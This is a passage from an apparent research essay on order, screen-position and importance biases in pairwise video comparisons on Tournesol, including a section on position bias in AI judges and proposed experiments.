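Hellström's explanation is that people do not compare the two items directly. They blend each one with a reference level, which is roughly what they expect such items to be like, and the two items can have different weights in the blend. If two items are equally good, the second one's lead is

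(w2 − w1) · (v − v0)

where w1 and w2 are the weights of the first and second items, v is how good the items are, and v0 is the reference level. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 1, and two equal videos are both one point better than the reference level. The second then leads by 0.2 points and wins about 55% of the time. If both are one point worse than the reference level, the first wins 55% of the time.

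A model with a single c for all pairs would not detect this. If half the pairs were good and half were poor, the two shifts would cancel and c would be near zero, even though order had influenced the judges on every pair.

Hellström tested the idea on 32 students who compared colour patterns and 30 people, mostly students, who compared seven-note jingles. The patterns appeared for a tenth of a second and the jingles lasted 1.4 seconds. Participants could say they couldn't decide instead of guessing. In both experiments, the second item had significantly more weight in the comparison than the first (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01), but the average preference for the second item was not significant (p = 0.09 and p = 0.35).

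Some researchers attribute the time-order error mainly to how people answer, for instance to a habit of picking one position when unsure. Hellström and colleagues cite two studies as evidence against this. The studies asked some people about the first item and others about the second, and the error hardly changed.

### How the delay changes the effect

Which item people overestimate can depend on the gap between the two. In experiments with gaps of several seconds, people generally overestimated the second item, except when both items were weak. With brief tones and short gaps, Hellström found the opposite pattern, which he attributed to the first tone having more weight in the comparison. So people could overestimate the first of two loud tones when the gap is short and the second when it is long.

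The gap between items has different effects with other materials. The weight of the second jingle rose as the gap grew from half a second to four seconds, but the colour patterns showed no clear trend. For vibrations on the skin, an earlier study by Preuschhof and colleagues found a larger order effect at a gap of 4.1 seconds than at 0.1 seconds. *The influence of prior experience and expected timing on vibrotactile discrimination* instead reports that, for gaps of up to 2.4 seconds, the effect was strongest at short gaps.

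A common explanation for the longer gaps is that the memory of the first item drifts. According to *Prior and Present Evidence*, the memory of the first vibration moves towards the average of all the vibrations in the task. In *Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination*, Kelber, Ulrich and colleagues (2026) describe a related theory in which the judge compares the second item with an internal reference that combines the first item with everything that came before it. On its own, this theory predicts that people notice changes in the second item more easily, but not that they favour it on average.

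### From seconds to minutes

None of these numbers can be applied directly to two lectures watched three days apart, because that gap is more than 60,000 times as long as the longest one in the jingle experiment. Drift may still occur, however. As the details fade, a judge may fill them in with what lectures are usually like, so that an excellent lecture is remembered as merely good and a terrible one as merely dull. The lecture seen last would then have an advantage when both are good and a disadvantage when both are poor.

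Judges also have ways to keep their opinion of a long video from drifting. Someone who decides right after a lecture that it was the best they had seen on the subject can remember that verdict for weeks after forgetting the examples. If an argument from the first lecture keeps coming back to mind, that lecture may even seem better with time.

On Tournesol, whether the video seen last gains or loses would depend on contributors' reference level. Hoang and colleagues thought that contributors in 2021 were mostly comparing videos they considered particularly worth recommending. If the reference level is a typical YouTube video, most pairs are above it and the last video watched should gain. If it is a typical Tournesol video, pairs above and below it should roughly balance. The reference level can move in this way, at least in the laboratory. When Hellström and colleagues mixed shorter and longer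 time intervals in the same block of trials, the time-order error shifted as their model predicted.

The order in which a question names the two options may also affect the answer. Hellström describes a study by Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann in which students compared tennis with soccer. When the question named tennis first, 35% found tennis more exciting, and when it named soccer first, 77% did. A similar question about teachers had the opposite effect, favoring the group named first. Hellström suggests that people saw sports as better than average and teachers as worse, which would fit his model, but he proposed this after seeing the results. Wänke proposes that people start from the features of whatever they are comparing and check whether the other option shares them. Under either explanation, a platform that always names the left video first in its question could produce an order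 effect even if both videos played at once.

### Contests and rankings

Contest results are often cited as evidence that going last helps. Wang and Pananjady list studies of figure skating, gymnastics, diving, synchronised swimming and music competitions in which order affected the judges' scores, most often favouring later performers. In figure skating, performing one place later raised a skater's percentile by 2% on average. If this means two percentage points and holds throughout the order, the last of 20 skaters would finish seven or eight places higher than an equally good skater who went first.

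Much of this advantage probably comes from having to score each performer before seeing the next. Judges tend to score cautiously at the start because they do not yet know how good the field is, and a very high first score leaves little room for anyone better. In Wang and Pananjady's model, a score depends on the performer's position and rank among those seen so far. The first performer always ranks first out of one, so this rank gives the judge no information about quality.

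In a pairwise comparison, the judge answers only after seeing both videos, so this kind of caution doesn't apply. Other causes that Wang and Pananjady mention still could, such as better memory for the last item or contrast with the previous one. The skating figure is therefore a poor guide to the size of any recency effect in video comparisons.

Bindas and colleagues showed three groups of 19, 19 and 11 students eight landscape pictures for 30 seconds each. After seeing all eight, the students gave each one a different score from 1 to 8. They repeated the task with the pictures in a different order, after 40 minutes in the first two groups and five weeks in the third. The researchers combined the scores using six voting methods. In the first and third groups, the two rounds' results did not correlate significantly, which the researchers took as a sign that order had influenced the vote.

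That conclusion doesn't follow, because with only eight pictures, even a fairly strong correlation can fail to reach significance. Also, no group saw the same order twice, so the students may simply have changed their minds, especially over five weeks.

The published averages allow a more direct check because two of the pictures swapped places between rounds. Picture H was last in the first round and fifth in the second, while picture E was fifth and then last. Averaged over both pictures, being last instead of fifth changed the score by −0.05 points in the first group, 0.00 in the second and −0.14 in the third, which gives no sign of an advantage for the last picture. In two of the three groups, H, the more popular of the two, scored higher when it was last, and E scored lower when it was last. Hellström's model predicts this pattern, but with 49 students and two pictures it could easily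 be chance.

### A classroom test of pairwise choices

*Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* gives more relevant evidence, because students watched whole presentations and then answered pairwise questions. Each of the ten class sessions had 8 to 12 projects, which students graded on a five-point scale. Whenever a student gave a project the same grade as an earlier one, an app asked which of the two was better. The analysis included 244 of the 288 students. It left out 13 who had not graded every project and 31 who had not entered their grades in the order of the presentations.

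The analysis counted how often a student's final order of equally graded projects ran exactly from earliest to latest, or exactly the other way:

| Grade | Earliest project on top | Latest project on top |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 19% | 16% |
| Very good | 17% | 10% |
| Good | 19% | 30% |
| Fair | 32% | 42% |
| Needs improvement | 14% | 43% |

Neither column differed significantly from what random reshuffling produced (p = 0.39 for primacy and p = 0.91 for recency). The grades also showed no sign of bias toward early or late projects.

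This is weak evidence against an order effect, because the test seems to have compared only five percentages in each column. In the table, earlier projects got the top two grades more often and later projects got the bottom three more often, the reverse of Koh's result with music. But students gave few low grades, so the percentages in the bottom rows are probably based on few cases.

The app's procedure could also have hidden a recency effect. It compared each new project with the lowest-placed one of the same grade, and moved the new project up only as long as it kept winning. Suppose a student has given three projects the same grade and answers by tossing a coin. The chance that the projects end up ranked from earliest at the top to latest at the bottom is 25%, because each new project has to lose only once. The chance of the reverse ranking is 12.5%, because the third project has to win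 twice. Random reshuffling gives each order a chance of 16.7%. Unsure students would therefore seem to favour earlier projects, and a real preference for recent ones would show only if it were stronger than this bias.

The order of presentations was also fixed in advance and not randomised for each student, so a run of strong projects late in a session could look like a recency effect. If seeing a project recently had already raised its grade, comparing it only with others of the same grade would hide some of the effect.

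### Tests of video quality

Video engineers often avoid order effects by playing both clips at once. In *FVV Live* (2020), viewers watched 30 pairs of synchronised clips side by side, and saw each pair twice with the sides swapped. In *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026), people watched two versions of a video simultaneously on separate displays for as long as they liked. These methods work for judging picture quality without sound, but not for comparing two lectures with sound.

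Apart from Lechiakh and Maurer's work on comparing several criteria, no published experiment seems to measure how viewing order affects which video people prefer. The closest is *Adaptive Paired-Comparison Method for Subjective Video Quality Assessment on Mobile Devices*, a study at Twitter by Storrs, Van Leuven and colleagues (2018). Raters watched two versions of a ten-second clip on a phone, one after the other in random order, and said whether the first or second looked better. One session had 22 raters and another had 24, and each rater judged 60 pairs per session.

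The method gave stable results. Both sessions included the same medium-quality clips, and their estimated quality differed between the two days by an effect size of only 0.06, compared with 0.89 when raters scored single clips from "bad" to "excellent". This stability does not rule out an order effect, because randomizing the order would mostly cancel the effect in the averages.

Storrs and colleagues do not report the share of comparisons that the second clip won, although their records should contain it. With 2,760 judgments, this share would have a standard error of about one percentage point if the judgments were independent. The software also tended to pair versions close in quality, where an order effect would be easiest to see.

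Viewing order may have little influence on where people look. In *Benchmark 3D eye-tracking dataset for visual saliency prediction on stereoscopic 3D video* (2018), one group watched the 2D versions of videos before the 3D versions, and another group watched the 3D versions first. Maps of where the two groups looked were similar, scoring 0.86 for 2D and 0.80 for 3D on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is chance. The study did not measure which video people preferred.

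### When people choose what to watch

Suggesting pairs of recently watched videos, as Hoang and colleagues proposed for Tournesol, would not show whether the video seen last has an advantage, because contributors choose what to watch and when, often for reasons related to how good the videos are.

The video seen last can win more often without any recency effect, because people search for better videos. Suppose a contributor watches a poor explanation of inflation on Monday, then searches for and finds a better one on Thursday. The second video wins because it is better, but an analyst sees only that the more recent one won. If such searches make the later video 0.3 points better on average, it wins about 57% of the time, just as it would if the videos were equal and there were a recency effect of c = 0.3. Searching can also make the earlier video the better one, if someone loves a video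 and then watches several weaker imitations.

Recent videos may also look strong because contributors open Tournesol when a video they have just finished impressed them. The older video they think to compare it with is probably memorable too, while forgettable videos never enter a comparison. People also rewatch their favourites, so a record of when someone last saw each video would list some as recent because the person already liked them.

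An analyst could adjust for each video's public score, but this would not account for the contributor's personal taste. Someone fascinated by volcanoes may watch volcano videos most often, and so most recently, and rate them above equally good videos on other subjects.

### A design that separates viewing order from side

To measure the recency effect, researchers would have to choose the videos and assign the viewing order at random. They would also have to assign each video's side of the screen at random, independently of the order. A simple way to separate side from order is to play each video alone in the middle of the screen, then show a still from each on the left and right when the judge answers.

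Suppose video A is 0.5 points better than B, the left-position effect is b = 0.2 and the recency effect is c = 0.3. A would win these shares of the votes:

| | A seen first | A seen last |
|---|---|---|
| A on the left | 59.9% | 73.1% |
| A on the right | 50.0% | 64.6% |

On the log-odds scale, the four results are 0.4, 1.0, 0.0 and 0.6. Their average is A's true lead, 0.5. The results average 0.7 when A is on the left and 0.3 when it is on the right, and half the difference is b, 0.2. They average 0.8 when A is seen last and 0.2 when it is seen first, and half that difference is c, 0.3.

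The researchers should also vary and record both the gap between the videos and the wait before the answer. If the first video is at a disadvantage because judges' memory of it fades, c should grow with the gap. If the last one gains because it is still vivid, c should shrink when judges wait a day before answering. Including some pairs of poor videos would test Hellström's explanation, which predicts that the first video should win more often in those pairs. The order in which the question names the two videos should also be random.

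If the delay is long, people bored by the first video may not return for the second, so the researchers would need to compare dropout rates across conditions.

The main obstacle to testing whether a delay favors the last video is the viewing time required. Suppose the last video wins 55% of the time after a three-day gap between videos and 50% with no gap. An experiment would need about 1,600 independent votes at each delay to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With pairs of twenty-minute lectures, that is more than 2,000 hours of viewing. Two-minute clips would reduce it to a little over 200 hours, and judges would still forget much of the first clip in three days.

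## How the most important criterion sways the overall choice

Judges can reasonably care more about some criteria than others, so a dominant criterion isn't in itself evidence of bias. A better test is to ask about the same options in two ways. Suppose people give reliability twice as much weight as clarity when they choose between two videos, but equal weight when they work out how much extra clarity would make up for a loss of reliability. Their values presumably haven't changed, so the form of the question must have changed the weights. Psychologists have found shifts like this in decisions about road safety, job applicants and medical treatment.

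### Choosing and matching

Theories of preference usually assume that equivalent ways of asking people what they prefer produce the same ranking, just as a pan balance and a spring scale should show the same object to be heavier. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012, first published in 1988) call this assumption procedure invariance in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. They tested it by comparing choice, where people pick one of the options, with matching, where they fill in a missing value that makes two options equally attractive. For example, a person might state what chance of winning $750 would be as good as a 1 in 10 chance of winning $2,500.

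Their best-known problem concerns road safety in Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. People considered two programmes:

| | Expected deaths per year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

About two-thirds of those who had to choose between X and Y picked X, which saves more lives. Others saw the same table without the cost of X, and filled in the cost that would make X and Y equally attractive. Only about 4% of them gave a figure above X's actual cost of $55 million, which would mean they preferred X at that cost.

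X costs $43 million more than Y and prevents 70 more deaths, or about $614,000 for each extra death prevented. Anyone who chooses X accepts that price. Someone who fills in $40 million for X is willing to pay only $28 million more than Y costs, or $400,000 per death, and so should choose Y when X costs $55 million. Most people in the matching group gave answers that implied choosing Y, while most people in the choice group chose X.

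Tversky and his co-authors called this the prominence effect, meaning that the more important attribute gets more weight in choice than in matching. They suggested that people who are choosing look for a simple reason to prefer one option, and that being better on the most important attribute is a reason they can easily defend. In matching, people have to trade deaths against dollars, so they can't ignore the cost.

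This explanation applies easily to video comparisons. A contributor asked which of two lectures deserves a wider audience can decide by thinking "this one is about something important", without weighing that importance against how unclear or inaccurate the lecture is.

### Later evidence and limits

In an earlier experiment, which Slovic published in 1975, people first adjusted pairs of options until the two seemed equally good, and later chose between them. If the options really were equal, the choices should have split about evenly, but people mostly chose the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important.

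Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *The prominence effect in health care priority setting*, with 1,348 participants from the Swedish public and an international group of experts. Participants took the role of policymakers and first matched medical treatments that differed in health risk and cost. When they then chose between treatments they had rated as equally good, 92% of the public and 84% of the experts favoured the one with the lower health risk, so expertise seems to have reduced the effect only slightly.

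However, neither choice nor matching necessarily reveals people's true values. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990), in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, proposed that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. People who fill in a missing cost answer in dollars, so they may give cost too much weight. This could explain part of the gap in the road-safety problem, rather than people giving lives too much weight when they choose. To check this, another group could fill in the missing number of deaths instead. If the two kinds of matching imply different prices for a life, neither can serve as a neutral standard.

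The task's goal may also matter. Fischer, Carmon and colleagues (1999), in *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, argued that people give the prominent attribute more weight when trying to tell options apart than when trying to make them equal. Voting for one of two videos is a task of the first kind. Tournesol's slider may fall in between, because a contributor has to decide how far to move it from the middle. To test this directly, researchers could ask some contributors to pick a winner and others to use the slider on the same pairs, then compare the weights that best explain each group's answers.

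### When extra weight changes the winner

Suppose video A explains a promising way to prevent malaria, but the presenter rambles and makes some mistakes. Video B is a clear and accurate explanation of how zips work. A leads by 1.5 points on importance, and B leads by one point on clarity and one on reliability. If the judge gives importance a weight of w and splits the rest equally between the other two criteria, A's overall lead is

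1.5w − (1 − w) = 2.5w − 1

The lead is zero when w is 0.4. The Bradley–Terry model then gives these results:

| Weight on importance | A's overall lead | A's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.50 | 37.8% |
| 0.33 | −0.17 | 45.8% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 56.2% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 62.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 73.1% |

The two videos are the same in every row. A judge who gives the three criteria equal weight slightly prefers B, while one who gives importance half the weight prefers A, and both judgments are reasonable.

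A researcher could add a matching task to test whether choosing inflates the weight. For example, judges could watch several edits of B, each with more muddled narration than the last, and pick the one that is as good overall as A. Suppose their answers imply a weight of 0.35 on importance, which would give A 46.9% of the votes, but A wins 56.2% when judges choose, which implies a weight of 0.5. That difference is enough to reverse the result. Because of the compatibility problem, the researcher should also have judges match on importance or reliability before treating 0.35 as the weight they would endorse.

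A criterion can also gain weight because something has just drawn attention to it, such as an alarming title, a news story about misinformation or the wording of the previous question. This salience is easier to test than importance because a researcher can assign it at random. Just before voting, half the judges could read a neutral sentence mentioning importance, and the other half a similar sentence mentioning clarity. If the first group gave importance a weight of 0.45 and the second 0.35, A would win 53.1% of the votes in one group and 46.9% in the other. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 1,000 independent votes per group. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the groups had different values to begin with, but a judge might reasonably take the sentence as a hint about what the platform wants.

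"Importance" has two meanings here. Tournesol's "important and actionable" criterion describes a video's content, whereas the importance effect concerns the weight that a judge gives to any criterion. If video A has the more important subject but video B is clearer, the effect favours B for a judge who cares most about clarity. The two meanings coincide only for judges who find "important and actionable" the most important or salient criterion. The distinction affects how to interpret Lechiakh and Maurer's measurement of an importance effect, because a preference for important subjects would be a narrower finding than a general tendency to overweight whichever criterion each judge finds most important or salient.

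### What Tournesol's data show

In a preliminary analysis from May 2021, Hoang and colleagues calculated correlations among all ten Tournesol criteria, including the main one. These correlations offer some clues about which criteria go with a favourable overall verdict, but the researchers discuss only the overlaps between optional criteria described earlier and do not single out importance as the strongest influence on the overall verdict. A few contributors provided most of the ratings, and they were unlikely to be representative, since the researchers expected young, male and technology-minded people to be overrepresented.

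More than 50 of the videos were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other video beat them on every criterion. Between any two such videos, each is better than the other on at least one criterion, so the overall winner depends on how much each criterion counts. Hoang and colleagues attribute the large number of Pareto-optimal videos to the ten criteria, which allow many trade-offs.

The correlations cannot show how much weight contributors gave each criterion, partly because some criteria vary more than others. Suppose a contributor's overall verdict is the average of importance and clarity, which are uncorrelated, and importance has twice the standard deviation of clarity across videos. Importance will then correlate with the verdict at 0.89 and clarity at 0.45, although the contributor weights them equally.

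When Hoang and colleagues looked only at the top 10% of videos, the correlations between criteria fell. They had expected this because of Berkson's paradox, in which selecting items for overall quality creates a trade-off between the qualities that got them selected. For example, a video with a weak score on importance can reach the top only if it does very well on another criterion.

If the verdict is the average of two unrelated criteria that follow normal distributions and vary equally, each criterion correlates with the verdict at 0.71 across all videos. Among the 10% of videos with the highest verdicts, that correlation falls to 0.38 and the criteria correlate with each other at −0.71, even though the judge still gives each criterion a weight of one half. Tournesol's full dataset has some of the same distortion, because contributors in 2021 were mostly comparing videos they already thought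 worth recommending.

Pooling contributors' answers can also mislead. Hoang and colleagues plotted the answers of two people who had rated similar videos. One kept the slider close to the middle, while the other often moved it towards the ends. In a pooled analysis, the second person's answers would influence the correlations more, even if both contributors had the same opinions.

An analyst could avoid some of these problems by fitting a separate model for each active contributor that predicts the overall verdict from the nine optional criteria. This would estimate the weight of each criterion while holding the others constant. The halo effect could still distort the estimates, and even an accurate weight would only describe how the contributor judged, which may differ from what they would endorse on reflection.

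Tournesol could compare these estimates with the weights that the same contributors set for their own recommendations. The two may differ for good reasons, since someone might want entertaining videos for themselves but prefer the platform to promote reliable ones to everybody else. It would be better to ask contributors directly how much each criterion should count when deciding what to recommend widely.

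### Several priorities in one judge

A judge may have conflicting reasons for liking or disliking a video, which a single Bradley–Terry score cannot show. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines the problems such conflicts can cause when people help design an automated decision rule, such as one that allocates kidneys or donated food. In its model, each person has several priorities, with weights that add up to 1, and each priority ranks whole rules from best to worst.

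They prove that the Bradley–Terry model and its close relatives are special cases of this more general model. These cases assume that how a priority bears on one decision never depends on the other decisions, and that the person can always resolve a conflict between priorities, apart from random error. Comparisons can mislead when either assumption fails.

The first assumption fails for priorities such as fairness or balance, which concern the overall pattern of decisions. For example, a feed might have two slots, each for a history or physics video, and a viewer might give a weight of 0.9 to having one of each and 0.1 to having more history. Which video would balance the feed depends on what is in the other slot. A viewer who compares a history video with a physics video without knowing this has no balance-related reason to prefer either, so the slight preference for history decides every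 answer.

A learning algorithm trained only on these comparisons will fill both slots with history. On a scale from 0 to 1, this feed is worth 0.10 to the viewer, and a balanced one is worth 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that when the arguments on each side cancel exactly, as they do here, no number of comparisons can show how much the viewer cares about balance. The viewer's top priority has no effect on the data, which is the opposite of the importance effect.

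Less symmetrical priorities affect the comparisons somewhat, but an algorithm can still infer them incorrectly. In another of their examples, a person wants slightly more than half of the goods to go to one recipient. The person favours that recipient in each comparison, so an algorithm that treats the comparisons as independent gives that recipient everything. Tournesol's "diversity and inclusion" criterion would not solve this problem for a feed, because it describes whether a single video celebrates diversity and appeals to minority groups, not whether the recommendations as a whole are varied.

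The second assumption fails when a judge has strong reasons on both sides. Flanigan and Si add up the evidence for each option separately. Let d be A's lead on a criterion, on a scale where the largest possible lead is 1, and let ω be that criterion's weight. Then

- the evidence for A is the sum of ω · d over the criteria on which A leads
- the evidence for B is the corresponding sum over the criteria on which B leads

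If the total evidence is below a threshold, the judge is indifferent. If there is enough evidence but the difference between the two sides is small compared with the total, the judge is in conflict. Otherwise, the judge has a clear preference.

In the example of malaria and zips, halving the leads to fit this scale puts A ahead by 0.75 on importance and B ahead by 0.5 on each of the other two criteria. Suppose the weights are 0.38 for importance and 0.31 each for clarity and reliability. The weighted evidence is then 0.285 for A and 0.310 for B. The total of 0.595 is above the threshold of 0.25 that Flanigan and Si use in their main test of forced choices. The difference is 0.025, about 4% of the total, and they count any difference under 25% of the total as conflict.

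If this judge has to choose, they may decide by their top priority alone and pick A every time. The ordinary model, with the noise level that Flanigan and Si use, predicts that a judge with these weights would choose A only 44% of the time. If A wins every time, an algorithm will estimate a weight above 0.4 for importance, although the judge's real weight is 0.38. In experiments by Slovic and by Persson and colleagues, participants said that two options were equally good and then chose the one that was better on the main attribute, which suggests that people often do decide by their top priority.

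### How forced choices distort the learned weights

Flanigan and Si tested the consequences in simulations. Each decision had five candidates described by five features, and an algorithm repeatedly asked a simulated judge which of two candidates to select. The algorithm chose questions it estimated would be informative and assumed the answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. They repeated this with 40 randomly drawn sets of true weights, most of which were concentrated on one or two features.

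The simulated judges answered clear cases normally but differed in how they settled cases of conflict or indifference. Some followed their top priority if it clearly favoured one candidate, and otherwise the next priority that did. Others chose at random, or chose the candidate most similar to themselves.

When judges followed their top priority, the algorithm overestimated that priority's weight by an average of 0.13 (standard error 0.01), and it did so in 38 of the 40 runs. Coin tosses did not raise the estimate, so indecision alone was not the cause.

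The extra weight usually did little harm to the algorithm's decisions:

| How judges settled undecided cases | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Similarity to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is a share of the typical gap in value between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss is a share of the largest possible gap. Judges who follow their top priority exaggerate something they care about, so the algorithm usually still picks a good candidate. For a video platform, this suggests that a moderate importance effect might barely change most recommendations but cause serious errors for some videos. The effect would do more damage if someone used the estimated weights themselves, for instance to report how much the public values reliability.

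These simulations show what happens if judges follow their top priority, but not how often real people do. Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision in 20 interviews from an earlier study, in which people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They found at least one sign, such as hedging or changing direction, in 18 interviews, and in eight of those the signs appeared in at least two of the three choices. But people often hedge when they think aloud, and choosing between two patients is much harder than most choices between videos.

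One remedy is to let judges say that they can't decide. In the simulations, this also helped the algorithm learn faster, because an undecided answer shows that the two sides are close. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. When ideal judges had to choose every time, the error after 100 questions was 0.16. Discarding the undecided answers raised it to 0.34. Forced choices did better only when the simulated judges were undecided most of the time, and that result assumed that the judges could still settle every conflict without bias.

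Letting judges distinguish indifference from conflict made almost no difference. That is encouraging for Tournesol, where a slider left at zero could mean either that two videos are equally good in every respect or that each has strong advantages. But the simulated judges reported indecision accurately, and Flanigan and Si warn that real people may say they are undecided to avoid the effort of deciding. Undecided answers may also be less informative on Tournesol because contributors choose which pairs to compare, whereas the algorithm selected its own questions.

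## Whether comparing several criteria reduces these biases

Asking about several criteria might well reduce bias in the overall verdict, but no experiment seems to have randomly given some judges one question and others several, then measured the effects of screen position, recency and importance. The closest work is *Volition Learning* (2023), a conference paper by Mohamed Lechiakh and Alexandre Maurer on learning what people would prefer to prefer. Nobody seems to have published a later analysis of the three effects in Tournesol's public data.

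### Who answers the extra questions

Each entry in those data identifies the contributor, the two videos, the criterion and the answer, according to Hoang and colleagues. If the files also preserve which video was on the left, an analyst could check whether the left video wins less often when the contributor answered the optional criteria than when they gave only an overall verdict.

A lower share of wins for the left video would not prove that the extra questions helped, because contributors decide for themselves when to answer them. Suppose half the contributors are careful, with a position effect of b = 0.1, half are hurried, with b = 0.3, and all make the same number of comparisons between equally good videos. The careful ones answer every criterion in 80% of their comparisons, and the hurried ones in 20%. The left video then wins 56.5% of the comparisons with one question and 53.5% of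 those with all the criteria, even though the extra questions changed nobody's choice.

Contributors also choose which pairs to compare, and they mostly pick good videos. Hoang and colleagues allow for this in Solidago by assuming that only 15% of rated videos are less worth recommending than a random YouTube video. In their simulations, the recovered scores were less accurate when users preferred to evaluate videos they liked. This adjustment accounts for which videos people rate, but not for which pairs they choose to compare on the nine additional criteria.

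A contributor might answer all the criteria only for videos they know well, where the better one is obvious to them. With a left-side bias of b = 0.3 and random sides, the left video wins 57.4% of the time when the two videos are equal, but only 51.4% when one leads by three points. This contributor would therefore look much less biased when answering all the criteria, even though b had not changed. Another contributor might answer all the criteria only when they find it hard to choose between two videos, and would look more biased for the same reason.

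Contributors can rate a video privately, and the public dataset includes only comparisons between two publicly rated videos. If people tend to think harder about sensitive subjects and keep those answers private, the dataset will be missing some of the most careful comparisons.

### Comparing the same person in both formats

An analyst can control for differences between contributors by comparing each contributor's single-question verdicts with their multi-criteria verdicts. In the example above, careful contributors choose the left video 52.5% of the time in both formats and hurried ones 57.4%, so the analyst would correctly find no effect. This comparison also largely cancels out a contributor's habit of entering their favourite video on the left, provided they do so equally often in both formats.

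Such a comparison can only use people who answer every criterion for some pairs but not for others. These people may be unusual, and they still choose which pairs to judge on every criterion. The analyst could match pairs with similar gaps in quality, but should estimate those gaps from other people's answers, because a contributor's own scores depend on the verdicts that the extra questions may have changed.

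Practice could also explain a weaker preference for the left. Because the overall question is the default, many contributors probably begin with it alone and switch on the other criteria once they have some practice. Comparing the last verdicts before the switch with the first ones after it would reduce this problem, but people may switch on the criteria just when they decide to take the task more seriously. Contributors who go back and forth are more informative, but someone who answers ten questions per comparison on a quiet Sunday and only one on a busy Monday would probably have been more careful on Sunday anyway.

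The importance effect needs a different approach, since a comparison with only an overall verdict does not record which video the contributor thought was more reliable or clearer. The analyst could use other contributors' judgments instead. Tournesol scores each criterion separately, so the analyst could test how strongly the gap between two videos' public reliability scores predicts the overall verdict in each format. Public scores are only a rough guide to one person's opinions, so the estimated weights would be less accurate. This matters less for comparing formats if the scores are about equally rough for both sets of pairs.

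Even then, the analyst could not tell whether answering the criteria changed a contributor's overall verdict. That would require the verdicts from before and after, and Tournesol's scoring uses only the contributor's latest comparison of each pair. The analyst could not measure the recency effect at all, because the platform does not record which video the contributor watched last.

### Evidence from AI judges

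AI judges allow cleaner comparisons because researchers can show a model the same pair in both orders without it remembering its earlier answer. But their position biases are often much stronger than people's and may have different causes, so the results can at most suggest ideas about human judges.

In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers compared AI-generated graphic designs, such as posters and logos, two at a time. Five judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography. The other five judged overall preference and whether the colours, layout and text matched the written brief. Six AI judges then compared the same pairs on the same criteria, seeing each pair in both orders. Depending on the model, they picked the same position both times, and so a different design each time, in 44% to 87% of pairs.

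Zhu and colleagues counted each of these contradictions as half right. On the two overall questions, the six AI judges agreed with the majority of the designers 55.1% of the time on average. On the seven specific criteria, they agreed 52.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. More position bias on the specific criteria could explain the difference, because every contradiction pulls the score towards 50%. The models may also have been worse at judging criteria such as visual hierarchy. Each criterion had its own set of 80 briefs, so some of the difference could come from the images.

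A specific question isn't necessarily easier for people to answer than a general one. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the average rank correlation between pairs of designers was about 0.16 for overall preference, 0.22 for whether the text matched the brief, and 0.10 for colour harmony. Anyone can check a poster for a missing word, but good designers may disagree about colours. If judges rely on screen position when they have little else to base a choice on, a question about colour harmony would be more prone to position bias than one about overall preference.

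More encouragingly, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) report that the judging procedure in *EigenBench* reduces some of the judges' biases. In this method, AI models judge how well other models' answers reflect a set of values. The judge first writes a reflection on each answer individually, then compares the two. For kindness, it compares them on eight criteria, including compassion and respect for the dignity of all beings, and gives a separate verdict on each.

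Their test varied the reflection step, not the number of criteria. In one version, five small AI models reflected on both answers and compared them in a single response. In the other, they wrote the two reflections first and then compared the answers. Each model saw every pair in both orders and could not declare a tie. The table shows the share of pairs in which a model chose the same position both times, first without the separate reflections and then with them.

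| AI judge | First answer both times | Second answer both times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2% → 2% | 40% → 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% → 5% | 7% → 10% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 9% → 13% | 18% → 2% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 42% → 24% | 3% → 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% → 17% | 4% → 2% |

On average, the judges contradicted themselves in 32% of pairs without the separate reflections and in 21% with them. Some of this improvement may have come from less guessing. A judge that tossed a coin each time would contradict itself in half of pairs, choosing the first answer twice in 25% and the second answer twice in another 25%, without favouring either position. The gap between these two rates is a better measure of a preference for one position. For GPT-4.1 Nano, it fell from 39 points to 21, a real reduction in bias. GPT-4o Mini became more consistent but no less biased, going from favouring the second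 answer by 9 points to favouring the first by 11.

With separate reflections, the judges' preferences also contradicted each other less often. They preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in an average of 4% of sets of three answers, compared with 9% without the reflections. This fits the idea that the reflections gave the judges more to base their decisions on.

Asking about a specific criterion can make position bias affect more choices, because the answers may differ less on that criterion than they do overall. Reflecting on each answer separately first can reduce this effect by helping the judge see a larger difference. Suppose an AI judge has a constant position effect of b = 0.5 and sees one answer as two points better overall. If it compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, it will choose the same position both times in 23% of pairs. This rises to 50% if the judge sees a lead of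 only half a point on a particular criterion, then falls to 42% if reflecting on each answer first lets it see a lead of one point on that criterion.

The same could be true of people, which suggests an easy addition to video comparisons. Judges could write a sentence or two about the first video before watching the second, and then about the second. These notes might also help with recency, because a judge who has forgotten the first lecture's examples could reread their opinion of them. But a judge who writes that the first lecture was excellent may then feel bound to stand by it.

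Neither study tested the main claim made for Tournesol's criteria, that comparing videos on them improves the overall verdict. Zhu and colleagues asked the overall question and the specific questions about different briefs, while Chang and colleagues collected verdicts on the criteria and combined them statistically.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would randomly assign judges to one of four formats:

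| Format | What the judge does after watching both clips |
|---|---|
| Overall only | Gives the overall verdict |
| Criteria first | Compares the clips on each criterion, then gives the overall verdict |
| Overall first | Gives the overall verdict, then compares the clips on each criterion |
| Pause | Waits about as long as the criteria would take, then gives the overall verdict |

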